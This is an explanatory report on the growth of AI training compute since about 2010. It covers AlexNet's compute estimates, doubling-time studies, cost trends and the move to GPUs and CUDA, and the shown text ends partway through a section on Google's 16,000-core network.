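# Why investment in AI computation rose after 2012

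## What were researchers and companies buying when they bought computation?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This adjustment takes arithmetic, and researchers call the total number of operations used to train a model its training compute. For most of the field's history, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After about 2010, training compute began doubling about every six months. Chips improved much more slowly, and the rest of the growth came from people paying to run more chips for longer.

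### Neural networks, training and inference

Most of the computation they bought was used for neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, loosely inspired by the brain. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one turns any negative sum into zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network processes a photograph. The first layer receives the pixels, early layers respond to lines and edges, later layers combine those into shapes, and the last layer gives a score to each kind of object that might be in the picture. "Deep" learning means that there is more than one layer between the input and the output.

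For one neuron, number i, in a layer with n inputs, the weighted sum is

b_i = W_i1 × a_1 + W_i2 × a_2 + … + W_in × a_n + v_i

where the a's are the inputs, the W's are the weights and v_i is a constant called the bias. Write the weights of the whole layer as a table, with one row per neuron, and the layer's work becomes a single operation from school algebra: a matrix times a list of numbers. Process many images at once and it becomes a matrix times a matrix. The tables are large. *Efficient Inferencing of Compressed Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has almost 17 million weights and needs as many multiplications for every image.

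Image networks also contain convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and compute the same weighted sum at each position. Programmers turn this into matrix multiplication too, by copying each patch of the picture into a column of a table. Warden (2015) wrote in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* that his work on speeding up neural networks meant, in practice, focusing on one function, general matrix multiplication (GEMM), from a software library that dates back to 1979. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that can do many at once, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU) originally built for video games, has a great advantage.

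A new network starts with random weights and gives useless answers. Training fixes this by trial and correction. The computer runs an image through the network (the forward pass) and compares the scores with the correct label; the size of the mistake is the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This backward pass goes by the name of backpropagation. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

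new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

and the cycle starts again with other images. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every layer needs one calculation to find the slopes for its own weights and another, of about the same size, to hand the error back to the layer before it. So, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI), training on an example takes about three times the arithmetic of simply running the network on it.

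Running a trained model is called inference. It requires only a forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, so one inference takes far less computation than a training run. But a company trains a model once and runs it every time somebody uses it, so inference can take more computation in total than training.

### AlexNet

None of these ideas was new in 2012. Backpropagation had caused great excitement in the 1980s but then disappointed people, especially in networks with many layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, says in its 2017 reprint that deep networks had fallen short because "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation."

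The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2006. From 2010, an annual contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of these images, sorted into 1,000 categories, and tested their programs on other images. A program could name five categories for each image, and its "top-5 error rate" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the best systems of the first two years made only marginal gains.

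Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, later named AlexNet, had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters (the weights and biases adjusted during training). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported an error rate of 15.3% for the winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, and 18.2% for a single network. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

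Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each when they came out. The whole network did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. It went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, adjusting the network after each batch, or about 840,000 times in total.

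It is hard to tell from this one case how much credit computation deserves. A Swiss laboratory had already won four image contests in 2011 with a network trained on GPUs, but it used smaller datasets and, according to Hsu, the field changed little. The Toronto team later called Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. Still, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of their network. Their experiments suggested, they wrote, that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available."

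Only four entrants in the ImageNet contest used GPUs in 2012. Sze and colleagues report that by 2014, 110 did, which was almost all of them. Google bought the company formed by the 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all put deep networks into their products.

### How much arithmetic was that?

The AlexNet paper gives no total for the operations in the training run. OpenAI, the AI company that Sutskever later co-founded, estimated it in a 2018 analysis called *AI and Compute*, and did so in two ways. The unit in both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ of them. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.)

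One way is to start from the hardware. At its peak a GTX 580 performs 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. There were two of them, and 5.5 days is the middle of the reported range. No chip runs at its peak for days on end, so OpenAI assumed, from its own experience, that the cards did a third of what they could:

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 496 petaFLOP

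OpenAI rounds this to 500. (Its printed formula leaves out the 86,400 seconds, though the answer plainly includes them.)

The other way ignores the hardware and counts the work. One forward pass through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion "multiply-adds", each of which is two operations, and the backward pass brings the total to three times that:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 486 petaFLOP

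OpenAI's published answer is 470 petaFLOP. The difference seems to come from rounding, which can be checked against the published layer sizes. In a convolutional layer, each neuron performs one multiply-add for every weight in its grid, and AlexNet's five convolutional layers perform 666 million in total. The other three layers, in which every neuron connects to every input, add 59 million. The total is about 0.724 billion rather than 0.75 billion, which brings the product to 469 petaFLOP. These counts also show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation a network like this one needs. The last three layers hold nearly all of the 60 million parameters but do only 8% of the arithmetic, because a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the picture.

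The two estimates differ by about 6%, which is closer than the precision of the methods would lead one to expect. The hardware estimate assumes that the chips ran at one third of their peak speed, but Epoch AI measured anything from 30% to 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs. At 75%, the estimate for AlexNet would be over 1,100 petaFLOP. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from another chip, and because the work rarely divides evenly among their many small processors. The length of the run is also uncertain. At one third of peak speed, five days gives about 450 petaFLOP and six days about 540. Counting operations avoids these uncertainties, but it leaves out small steps and treats the factor of three as exact, though it varies somewhat with the design of the network. If the count is right, Krizhevsky's cards ran at about 31% of their peak.

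OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be right only within a factor of two or three. Current practice is not much stricter. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives precedence to a counted total wherever there is enough detail for one, and allows for an error of a factor of three even in its most confident class of estimates. This is accurate enough for long-run trends because the growth in computation has been far larger than the error. By one Epoch AI count, 33 publicly disclosed models had each used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 million times as much as AlexNet.

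### Four things that people call "compute" or "investment"

The 470 petaFLOP estimate covers one training run of one network, and a laboratory's total compute is much larger. Krizhevsky spent about a year changing the settings and retraining before he had a network that could win, and the estimate excludes those earlier attempts. It also excludes the other six networks in the winning entry, two of which were first trained on a collection of 15 million images. If the two cards had run continuously for a year, they would have done about 66 times as much computation as the final run.

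Companies also buy computation for inference, which can quickly exceed the amount used for training. Training AlexNet took as much arithmetic as using it to label about 324 million images. According to Sze and colleagues, Facebook was receiving more than 350 million images a day by 2017, so running AlexNet once on each would have used more computation every day than the entire training run. OpenAI believed in 2018 that most neural-network computation went to inference.

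The dollar cost of a run depends heavily on what one includes, so two honest figures for the same model can be far apart. The two cards cost about $1,000 to buy, but if that price is spread over three years of use, five and a half days comes to about $5, plus electricity. OpenAI put the purchase price of the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 in the single-digit millions of dollars, and also noted that any one run's share was much lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* counts only the computation in the final run, and notes that a company like Google pays less for an hour on its own chips than a customer would, having already paid to develop them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts hardware, energy and the pay of research staff, for experiments as well as final runs.

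Capital expenditure is what a company spends in a given period on long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The figure is easy to find in company accounts, but it is also easy to mistake for the amount spent on training AI models in that period. A data centre bought this year will train models for years, and it will also serve users and perhaps do work unrelated to AI.

The claim that something changed around 2012 is about training compute, the number of operations in a single training run. OpenAI chose that measure because it seemed the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. In the years after AlexNet, a laboratory with a thousand GPUs often could not use them all to train one model. The four quantities can also change independently. If chips get cheaper, runs can grow while their cost stays the same, and if a company gains a billion users, its capital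 expenditure can rise sharply without any run getting larger. Evidence about spending is therefore relevant to the claim only once we know how much of the money went to training individual models.

People have offered several explanations for the growth, and more than one may be right. Hardware became cheaper and better suited to neural networks, so the same budget paid for a larger training run. Researchers expected models trained with more computation to make fewer mistakes or do things that models trained with less could not. Companies expected better models to earn or save more money than they cost to train. Competition may also have pushed companies to spend more than they otherwise would have, for fear that a rival would build better models first.

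## Did training computation really start growing faster around 2012?

Training compute did start growing much faster around 2012. Two research groups have compared the decades before and after, and both found that its doubling time fell from about two years to less than six months. They disagree about how fast it has grown since the change, which may have begun in 2010.

### How researchers measured the change

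Every study uses the same basic method. Researchers collect well-known models, estimate the training compute of each, and plot it against the publication date on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the amount by ten. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and its slope gives the doubling time. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Doubling every 24 months therefore means growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and doubling every six months means growing by a factor of 4.

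Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 models for OpenAI's 2018 analysis. They looked for results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, had used the most training compute, which they estimated at 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. In 2019 OpenAI added ten older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network. Many old papers leave out what computers the researchers used, so OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for the older results.

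Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of the computation used to train 123 models from 1952 to 2022. They included a model only if it learned from data, came with experimental results, advanced the state of the art and was notable, for example because it had more than 1,000 citations or ran in an important product. They fitted lines to different periods and repeated each fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the models. Each time, they also multiplied every estimate by a random number between a half and two, to see how much errors in the estimates could change the slope.

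Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It also looked separately at frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Its *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates last updated on November 5, 2026, tracks frontier language models, which learn by predicting text.

| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
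|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2019) | 10 older results | 1959–2012 | about 24 months | 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 notable models | 1952–2009 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 large, well-known models | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 notable models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| Epoch AI (2024) | notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |
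| Epoch AI (2024) | frontier models | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI (2026) | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The difference in doubling time between the two eras is far larger than the uncertainty. Sevilla and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 16 to 31 months before 2010 and from 5.0 to 6.2 months afterwards. The earlier estimate uses only 19 models from a 58-year period, but the doubling time in OpenAI's smaller sample is nearly the same. OpenAI also noticed that the booms and busts in enthusiasm for AI during those decades had little effect on how much compute researchers used.

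Comparing two training runs gives a rough check on the growth rate. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest publicly known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times as much, or 30 doublings in 153 months, one every 5.1 months. If both estimates were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 4.6 and 5.7 months. Doubling every two years over the same period would have produced a training run only about 80 times as large as AlexNet's.

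### Why the estimates differ

Over five years, training compute would grow about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's estimated doubling time of 3.4 months, but about 1,700-fold at the 5.6 months estimated by Sevilla and colleagues.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of period. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years that OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models. OpenAI's result therefore holds with twice as many models, but only for those years. In late 2015 a few companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as earlier growth would have predicted, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. A period that ends in 2017 starts with ordinary models and ends with some of these larger models, which makes the trend line steeper. Without the larger models, the doubling time for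 the same years is 4.5 months.

Sevilla and colleagues therefore prefer to describe two trends after 2015, in which training computation doubled every five to six months for ordinary models and roughly every ten months for very large ones. They are not confident in the distinction, and it warrants caution because they first picked out the very large models by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice.

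Short periods can also mislead. The same data give a doubling time of 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022. Growth therefore looks faster in each half of the decade than in the whole decade, where the doubling time is 5.7 months. This is possible because the trend line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, since many smaller models entered the sample. Alex Lyzhov, who looked only at the largest models, concluded in 2021 that growth had almost stopped, because OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

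The fast growth OpenAI reported and the stall Lyzhov reported both depend heavily on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, which has since changed. OpenAI's factor of 300,000 implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists the model at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less, without explaining the change. If the new figure is right, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero was just under six months, and GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

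That doesn't settle how fast the largest runs grew, because the same table puts Google's 2016 translation system at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The doubling time from AlexNet to that system is again 3.5 months. But the compute estimate for that system is uncertain too. OpenAI reached a similar number by multiplying the compute of a research version by about 32 to allow for the production version's larger dataset. The growth rate of the largest runs before 2018 is therefore much less certain than the long-run average.

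### What "notable" leaves out

A different choice of models can also make growth look slow. The Transformer, the network design that today's language models build on, came out in June 2017 and took about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. That is 16 times as much as AlexNet, or one doubling every 14 months. OpenAI left it out of the trend and listed it separately among important results that had needed only modest compute. In Epoch AI's table, the notable models of 2017 range from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a difference of over 300,000 times. The fitted lines describe the average of this wide spread, and plenty of good research used far less computation.

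Choosing notable models biases the estimated growth rate only if the selection changes over time. A constant preference for large models would make the whole line too high but leave its slope correct. The selection did change, however. New papers have had little time to collect citations, so from 2020 onwards Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement about what was notable. Large models attract attention, which could make recent growth look too fast. Sevilla and colleagues expected the opposite bias, because compute for the largest models in their data had been growing more slowly than for the rest. Secrecy also makes growth look slower than it is, because a company's biggest model drops out of the data if nobody outside can estimate its compute.

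These biases could easily change the estimated doubling time by a month or so, but they could hardly make growth of 1.5 times a year look like growth of more than 4 times a year for over a decade.

Epoch AI's most recent fit uses 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025. The headline says training computation has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, while the results table gives 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Both figures are close to what Sevilla and colleagues found with a quarter as many models.

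### Did growth at the frontier slow down after 2018?

Growth in training compute probably slowed later, though the size of the slowdown depends on how one fits the trend. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024. A line with a bend fits the data much better than a straight one. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, the bend is in 2018, and compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year after that, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

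That version leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into playing simulated games. Including them, at the high estimates Epoch AI used at the time, lowers growth after the bend to 3.3 times a year. If the two programs are left out and the line is allowed to jump as well as bend, growth after the break is 4.8 times a year. In the preferred version, the bend could fall anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019.

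Growth in training computation shows no clear slowdown across notable models as a whole. The slowdown at the frontier may have happened because early training runs were small compared with what people could already afford, which left room for a few years of unusually fast growth.

Epoch AI also tested its growth rate on models it already knew about. If training computation had grown fourfold each year after GPT-3 in May 2020, it would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. Fivefold growth would have brought it to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

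The current figure of 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, may mean that growth at the frontier has sped up a little since 2024. But it covers only language models and starts in 2020. Training computation for language models grew much faster than this before 2020, as they caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

### 2010 or 2012?

People often date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet's win in September 2012. OpenAI's 2018 sample also began that year, so it could not show whether faster growth had started earlier.

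Sevilla and colleagues argue that the faster growth began in 2010. By then researchers were already training large models on GPUs, and some deep networks had clearly beaten older methods, for example at reading handwritten digits. At a 2009 workshop, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton suggested that speech recognition would need deep networks, and by early 2012 the field's four leading laboratories broadly agreed. AlexNet was not the first network of its size or of its depth.

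The fitted slopes are too similar to show whether the faster growth began in 2010 or 2012. The doubling time is 5.6 months if the later era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012. Moving the end of the earlier era from 2009 to 2011 changes its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months. The choice of date has little effect partly because only seven models in the sample come from 2010 and 2011.

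Individual training runs are more informative. The old trend was at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at the end of 2009 and would have reached about 6 × 10¹⁴ by September 2012. AlexNet used roughly 800 times that. But according to Epoch AI's table, a language model from Johns Hopkins University had already used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in September 2010, about 200 times the old trend's value for that month. Several image networks from Toronto and the Swiss laboratory IDSIA were 70 to 130 times above the old trend in 2011. A network that Google researchers published in July 2012 used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than AlexNet.

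This evidence favours 2010, though not by much. Four other notable models of 2010, all for images, stayed within about six times the old trend, so at the end of that year there was little reason to suspect a lasting change. Epoch AI also raised the possibility that growth has been speeding up gradually over the long run, in which case there would be no single date. Since 2010, however, a model of steadily accelerating growth fits no better than a straight line.

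What 2012 does mark is the point after which a whole field followed, as the rush to GPUs in the ImageNet contest shows.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training computation from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and how long they ran. Comparing these three factors across two training runs shows where the growth in computation came from, provided that the chips ran at the same fraction of their peak speed in both.

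Take AlexNet and Xception, an image network that Google published in 2016. For Xception, OpenAI assumed 60 GPUs running for 30 days at a peak of 8.5 trillion operations per second, and again that they achieved a third of it. Compared with AlexNet's two GPUs, 5.5 days and 1.58 trillion, the increase is

(60 ÷ 2) × (30 ÷ 5.5) × (8.5 ÷ 1.58) ≈ 30 × 5.5 × 5.4 ≈ 880

Because the three factors multiply, the fair way to divide credit for the growth is by their logarithms, which add. By this measure, more chips account for half of the growth, and longer runs and faster chips for a quarter each. These shares depend on what counts as a chip. Xception was trained on Nvidia's K80, a card with two processors. It would be equally valid to count each processor as a chip, which gives 60 times as many chips, each 2.7 times as fast.

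The split also depends on which training run is compared. Later in 2016, Google published Neural Architecture Search, a system that designed neural networks automatically by training many candidates and learning from the results. It ran for 28 days on 800 slower GPUs, each performing 4.2 trillion operations per second. It used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, and 70% of that growth came from using more chips.

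But the system divided its 800 GPUs among many small networks. By OpenAI's count, it trained 12,800 of them, and each took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of what AlexNet had needed. Using 800 GPUs is much easier when the work consists of thousands of separate jobs. If training compute means the operations used to train a single network, this was a very large experiment made up of small training runs.

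Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018, so the evidence for later years doesn't depend on two or three examples.

| Comparison | More chips | Longer runs | Faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to Xception | 30 times (50%) | 5.5 times (25%) | 5.4 times (25%) |
| AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search | 400 times (70%) | 5.1 times (19%) | 2.7 times (11%) |
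| Frontier models since 2018, per year | 1.69 times (41%) | 1.53 times (33%) | 1.41 times (27%) |

The yearly factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. The figures probably differ because developers don't always report all three numbers, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. Better use of the chips may also have contributed, since the share of peak speed that developers achieved rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with data.

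*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines the machines instead of the training runs. It found that the speed of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This gives faster chips a larger share than the table does, but it leaves out the growing length of training runs. In all of these comparisons, more chips contributed at least as much as faster ones.

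### How fast did spending grow?

To find out how much more money people spent, researchers also need to know what the hardware cost.

The best-documented estimate of growth in training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which covers 41 frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. The paper adds the cost of servers and networking to chip prices and assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. For each training run, it counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

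The result is similar, at 2.5 times a year, using the rental price of the chips instead. It rises to 3.0 without the models that Google trained on its own chips. Google doesn't sell these chips, and the researchers had to estimate their cost. Cost figures also depend heavily on the accounting. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million by this method, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

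If the cost of a training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year while compute grew by a factor of 4.2, then, again using logarithms, higher spending accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for the rest. This division is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and years.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the purchase price of the leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly, at 1.9 times a year since 2019. They attribute the difference from 2.4 to longer training runs, which each use up more of a machine's life, and to growing spending on research staff. The point about staff must be a mistake, because the figure of 2.4 includes only hardware and electricity. Longer runs are enough to explain the difference, since they cite growth in run length of 1.4 times a year, and 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7.

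More recently, costs seem to have risen faster. Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of 5. This implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate finding that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. On these figures, spending accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in compute.

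Companies' total spending on compute is rising at similar rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it is quadrupling each year at the AI company Anthropic and tripling each year at OpenAI, though these totals include inference and experiments.

No comparable cost series covers 2012 to 2015, when the change became plain. The price data behind the 2.4 figure begin in 2015, and Pilz and colleagues considered their data from before 2019 too thin to fit a trend. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI reaches back to 2009 and, based on 23 models, estimates that costs grew about 3.5 times a year up to August 2015. But it calculated nearly all of those costs by dividing each model's training compute by the average compute a dollar bought at the time. The estimate therefore reflects the growth in compute, adjusted for a general price trend, and adds no independent evidence about what anyone paid.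 For nine of the models, Epoch AI could use the price of the actual GPUs. Those nine suggest growth of about 7 times a year, with an interval from 4 to 14, but Epoch AI gave this result little weight.

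## How did hardware make larger training runs affordable?

Hardware made larger training runs affordable mostly in one step, when researchers moved neural networks from ordinary processors to gaming chips between about 2008 and 2010. These chips did the same work at least ten times as fast and cost a few hundred dollars each. After that, computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, far too slowly to explain the later growth in training compute.

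### Why gaming chips suit neural networks

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has to run any program quickly, including programs in which each step depends on the one before. Much of the chip therefore goes to caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and to circuits that control the order of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has the narrower job of drawing images, such as the frames of a video game, and it works out the colours of a huge number of pixels independently, using the same short calculation. Designers can therefore give most of the chip to arithmetic, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng explained in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). The card they used, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 240 small processors, while the CPU in the same computer had two. Computing a layer of a neural network is a similar job, since thousands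 of neurons each compute a weighted sum that doesn't depend on the others.

A chip can use its full arithmetic speed only if its memory supplies numbers fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, and GPUs typically had more than ten times as much of it as CPUs, according to *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008). The gaming card used in the paper, the 8800 GTX, could move 86.4 billion bytes and perform 346 billion operations a second. A weight takes up four bytes, so the card could fetch 21.6 billion weights a second and needed to do 16 operations with each to keep its processors busy. In a layer where every neuron connects to every input, one image needs only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the processors would be idle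 about seven-eighths of the time. Processing a batch of 128 images together, as in AlexNet's training, raises this to 256 operations per weight, which is more than enough.

Moving data between the computer and the card was slower still. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, with 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on copying the numbers to the card and back. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large chunks. This works for neural networks because training reuses the same weights many times.

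GPUs were also cheap, because gamers had already paid for their development. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) warned that using specialised hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster", and one of its three authors had been involved in several such failures. The specialised machines were expensive and unreliable, came with poor software and were obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and new cards ran old programs faster. The latest upgrade had doubled the speed of the three researchers' program.

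### Programming a GPU before and after CUDA

In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues had to express their calculations as drawing operations to run them on a graphics card. They stored each table of weights as an image, then had the card draw a rectangle using a short program that calculated the "colour" of each pixel. The finished picture contained the result. This worked for steps that treat every number separately, but a neuron's weighted sum combines many numbers, and the program for one pixel could not pass anything to the program for the next. The card therefore had to draw a series of pictures, each of which added up part of the sum. Training a network with just two layers took about twenty of these small programs.

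The speedup was modest. On a network with 1,000 neurons in its middle layer, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code on an Intel CPU. However, Intel's tuned software made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. With 200 neurons, the card was slower than the tuned CPU. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI ran up to seven times as fast as the ordinary code, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many mistakes.

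Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) found in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* that their GPU program ran convolutional networks 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as plain CPU code. Rewriting the convolutions as matrix multiplications and using a tuned library made the CPU code 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. The GPU program was therefore only 30% to 50% faster than good CPU code, which gave few researchers a reason to learn graphics programming.

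Ian Buck, who had worked on the 2005 experiment, helped create CUDA at Nvidia, which released it in 2007. CUDA lets people program a GPU in a language close to C, without having to express their calculations as graphics operations. The programmer writes a function once, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it, called threads, on different pieces of data. Threads in the same group share a small, fast memory, so they can compute a weighted sum together.

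Dan Cireşan, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, told Nvidia's *CUDA Spotlight* that in 2006 he had considered rewriting an image-processing program as graphics operations but decided it would take too long. In 2008, while finishing his doctorate, he was running experiments on 20 computers but still had to keep his networks small. His adviser then bought a GTX 280 graphics card the week it came out. Within several days of starting to use CUDA, Cireşan had one part of his program running 20 times as fast as before.

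Even with CUDA, researchers had to write much of their own code. Nvidia supplied a library for ordinary matrix multiplication, but no library existed for convolutional networks, so Cireşan wrote all of that code himself. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of tuned routines for convolutions and other common neural-network operations. Almost every team in the ImageNet contest was already using GPUs by then, so cuDNN made an established method easier and faster but cannot have started the move to GPUs.

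### How much faster were GPUs?

Training neural networks became much faster within two years of CUDA's release. In 2009 Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data, 12 to 72 times as fast on a GPU as on a two-core CPU running a tuned library. The gains were largest for the largest networks. Training one with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. Raina and colleagues estimated that earlier published networks of this kind had fewer than 4 million weights. The GPU was only about ten times as fast for a design in which each group of neurons received input from one patch of the image, because the work then consisted of many small multiplications. In the same year Scherer and Behnke reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*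 that CUDA had made their training about 100 times as fast.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the extra speed to break a record. They trained ordinary networks of up to 12 million weights with plain backpropagation, an algorithm they called "ancient", on a GTX 280 graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the previous record, which had required a more complicated method. Training took just under five days (114.5 hours). On a CPU it would have taken about six months, which helps to explain why nobody had tried it.

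*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011) reports that convolutional networks ran 10 to 60 times faster on GPUs than with CPU code, and that a newer gaming card made them another two to three times faster. This speed also made it practical to repeat training runs. One experiment involved training the same network 100 times from different random starting weights to see how much the results varied. Each pass through the images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. At five passes per network, the whole experiment needed about 12 days of GPU time, compared with two years on one CPU.

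Speedups like these depend on how well the CPU program was written. When Catanzaro and colleagues classified new examples, their GPU program was 81 to 138 times as fast as the standard CPU software, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as a CPU program they had written themselves. Nvidia estimates that its chips are about ten times as fast as CPUs for large matrix multiplications. Ten times is therefore a cautious estimate of what the chip itself contributed. It may well be too low for large networks, since Raina and colleagues found a larger speedup even against tuned CPU code.

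### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's 12 GPUs

A company with enough money could train a very large network without GPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained one on 1,000 Google machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. The network had about a billion weights, roughly 100 times as many as other large networks of the time. Google's software spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and trained five copies together. Although the training data, single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, had no labels, one neuron learned to respond to faces, and others to cats and human bodies.

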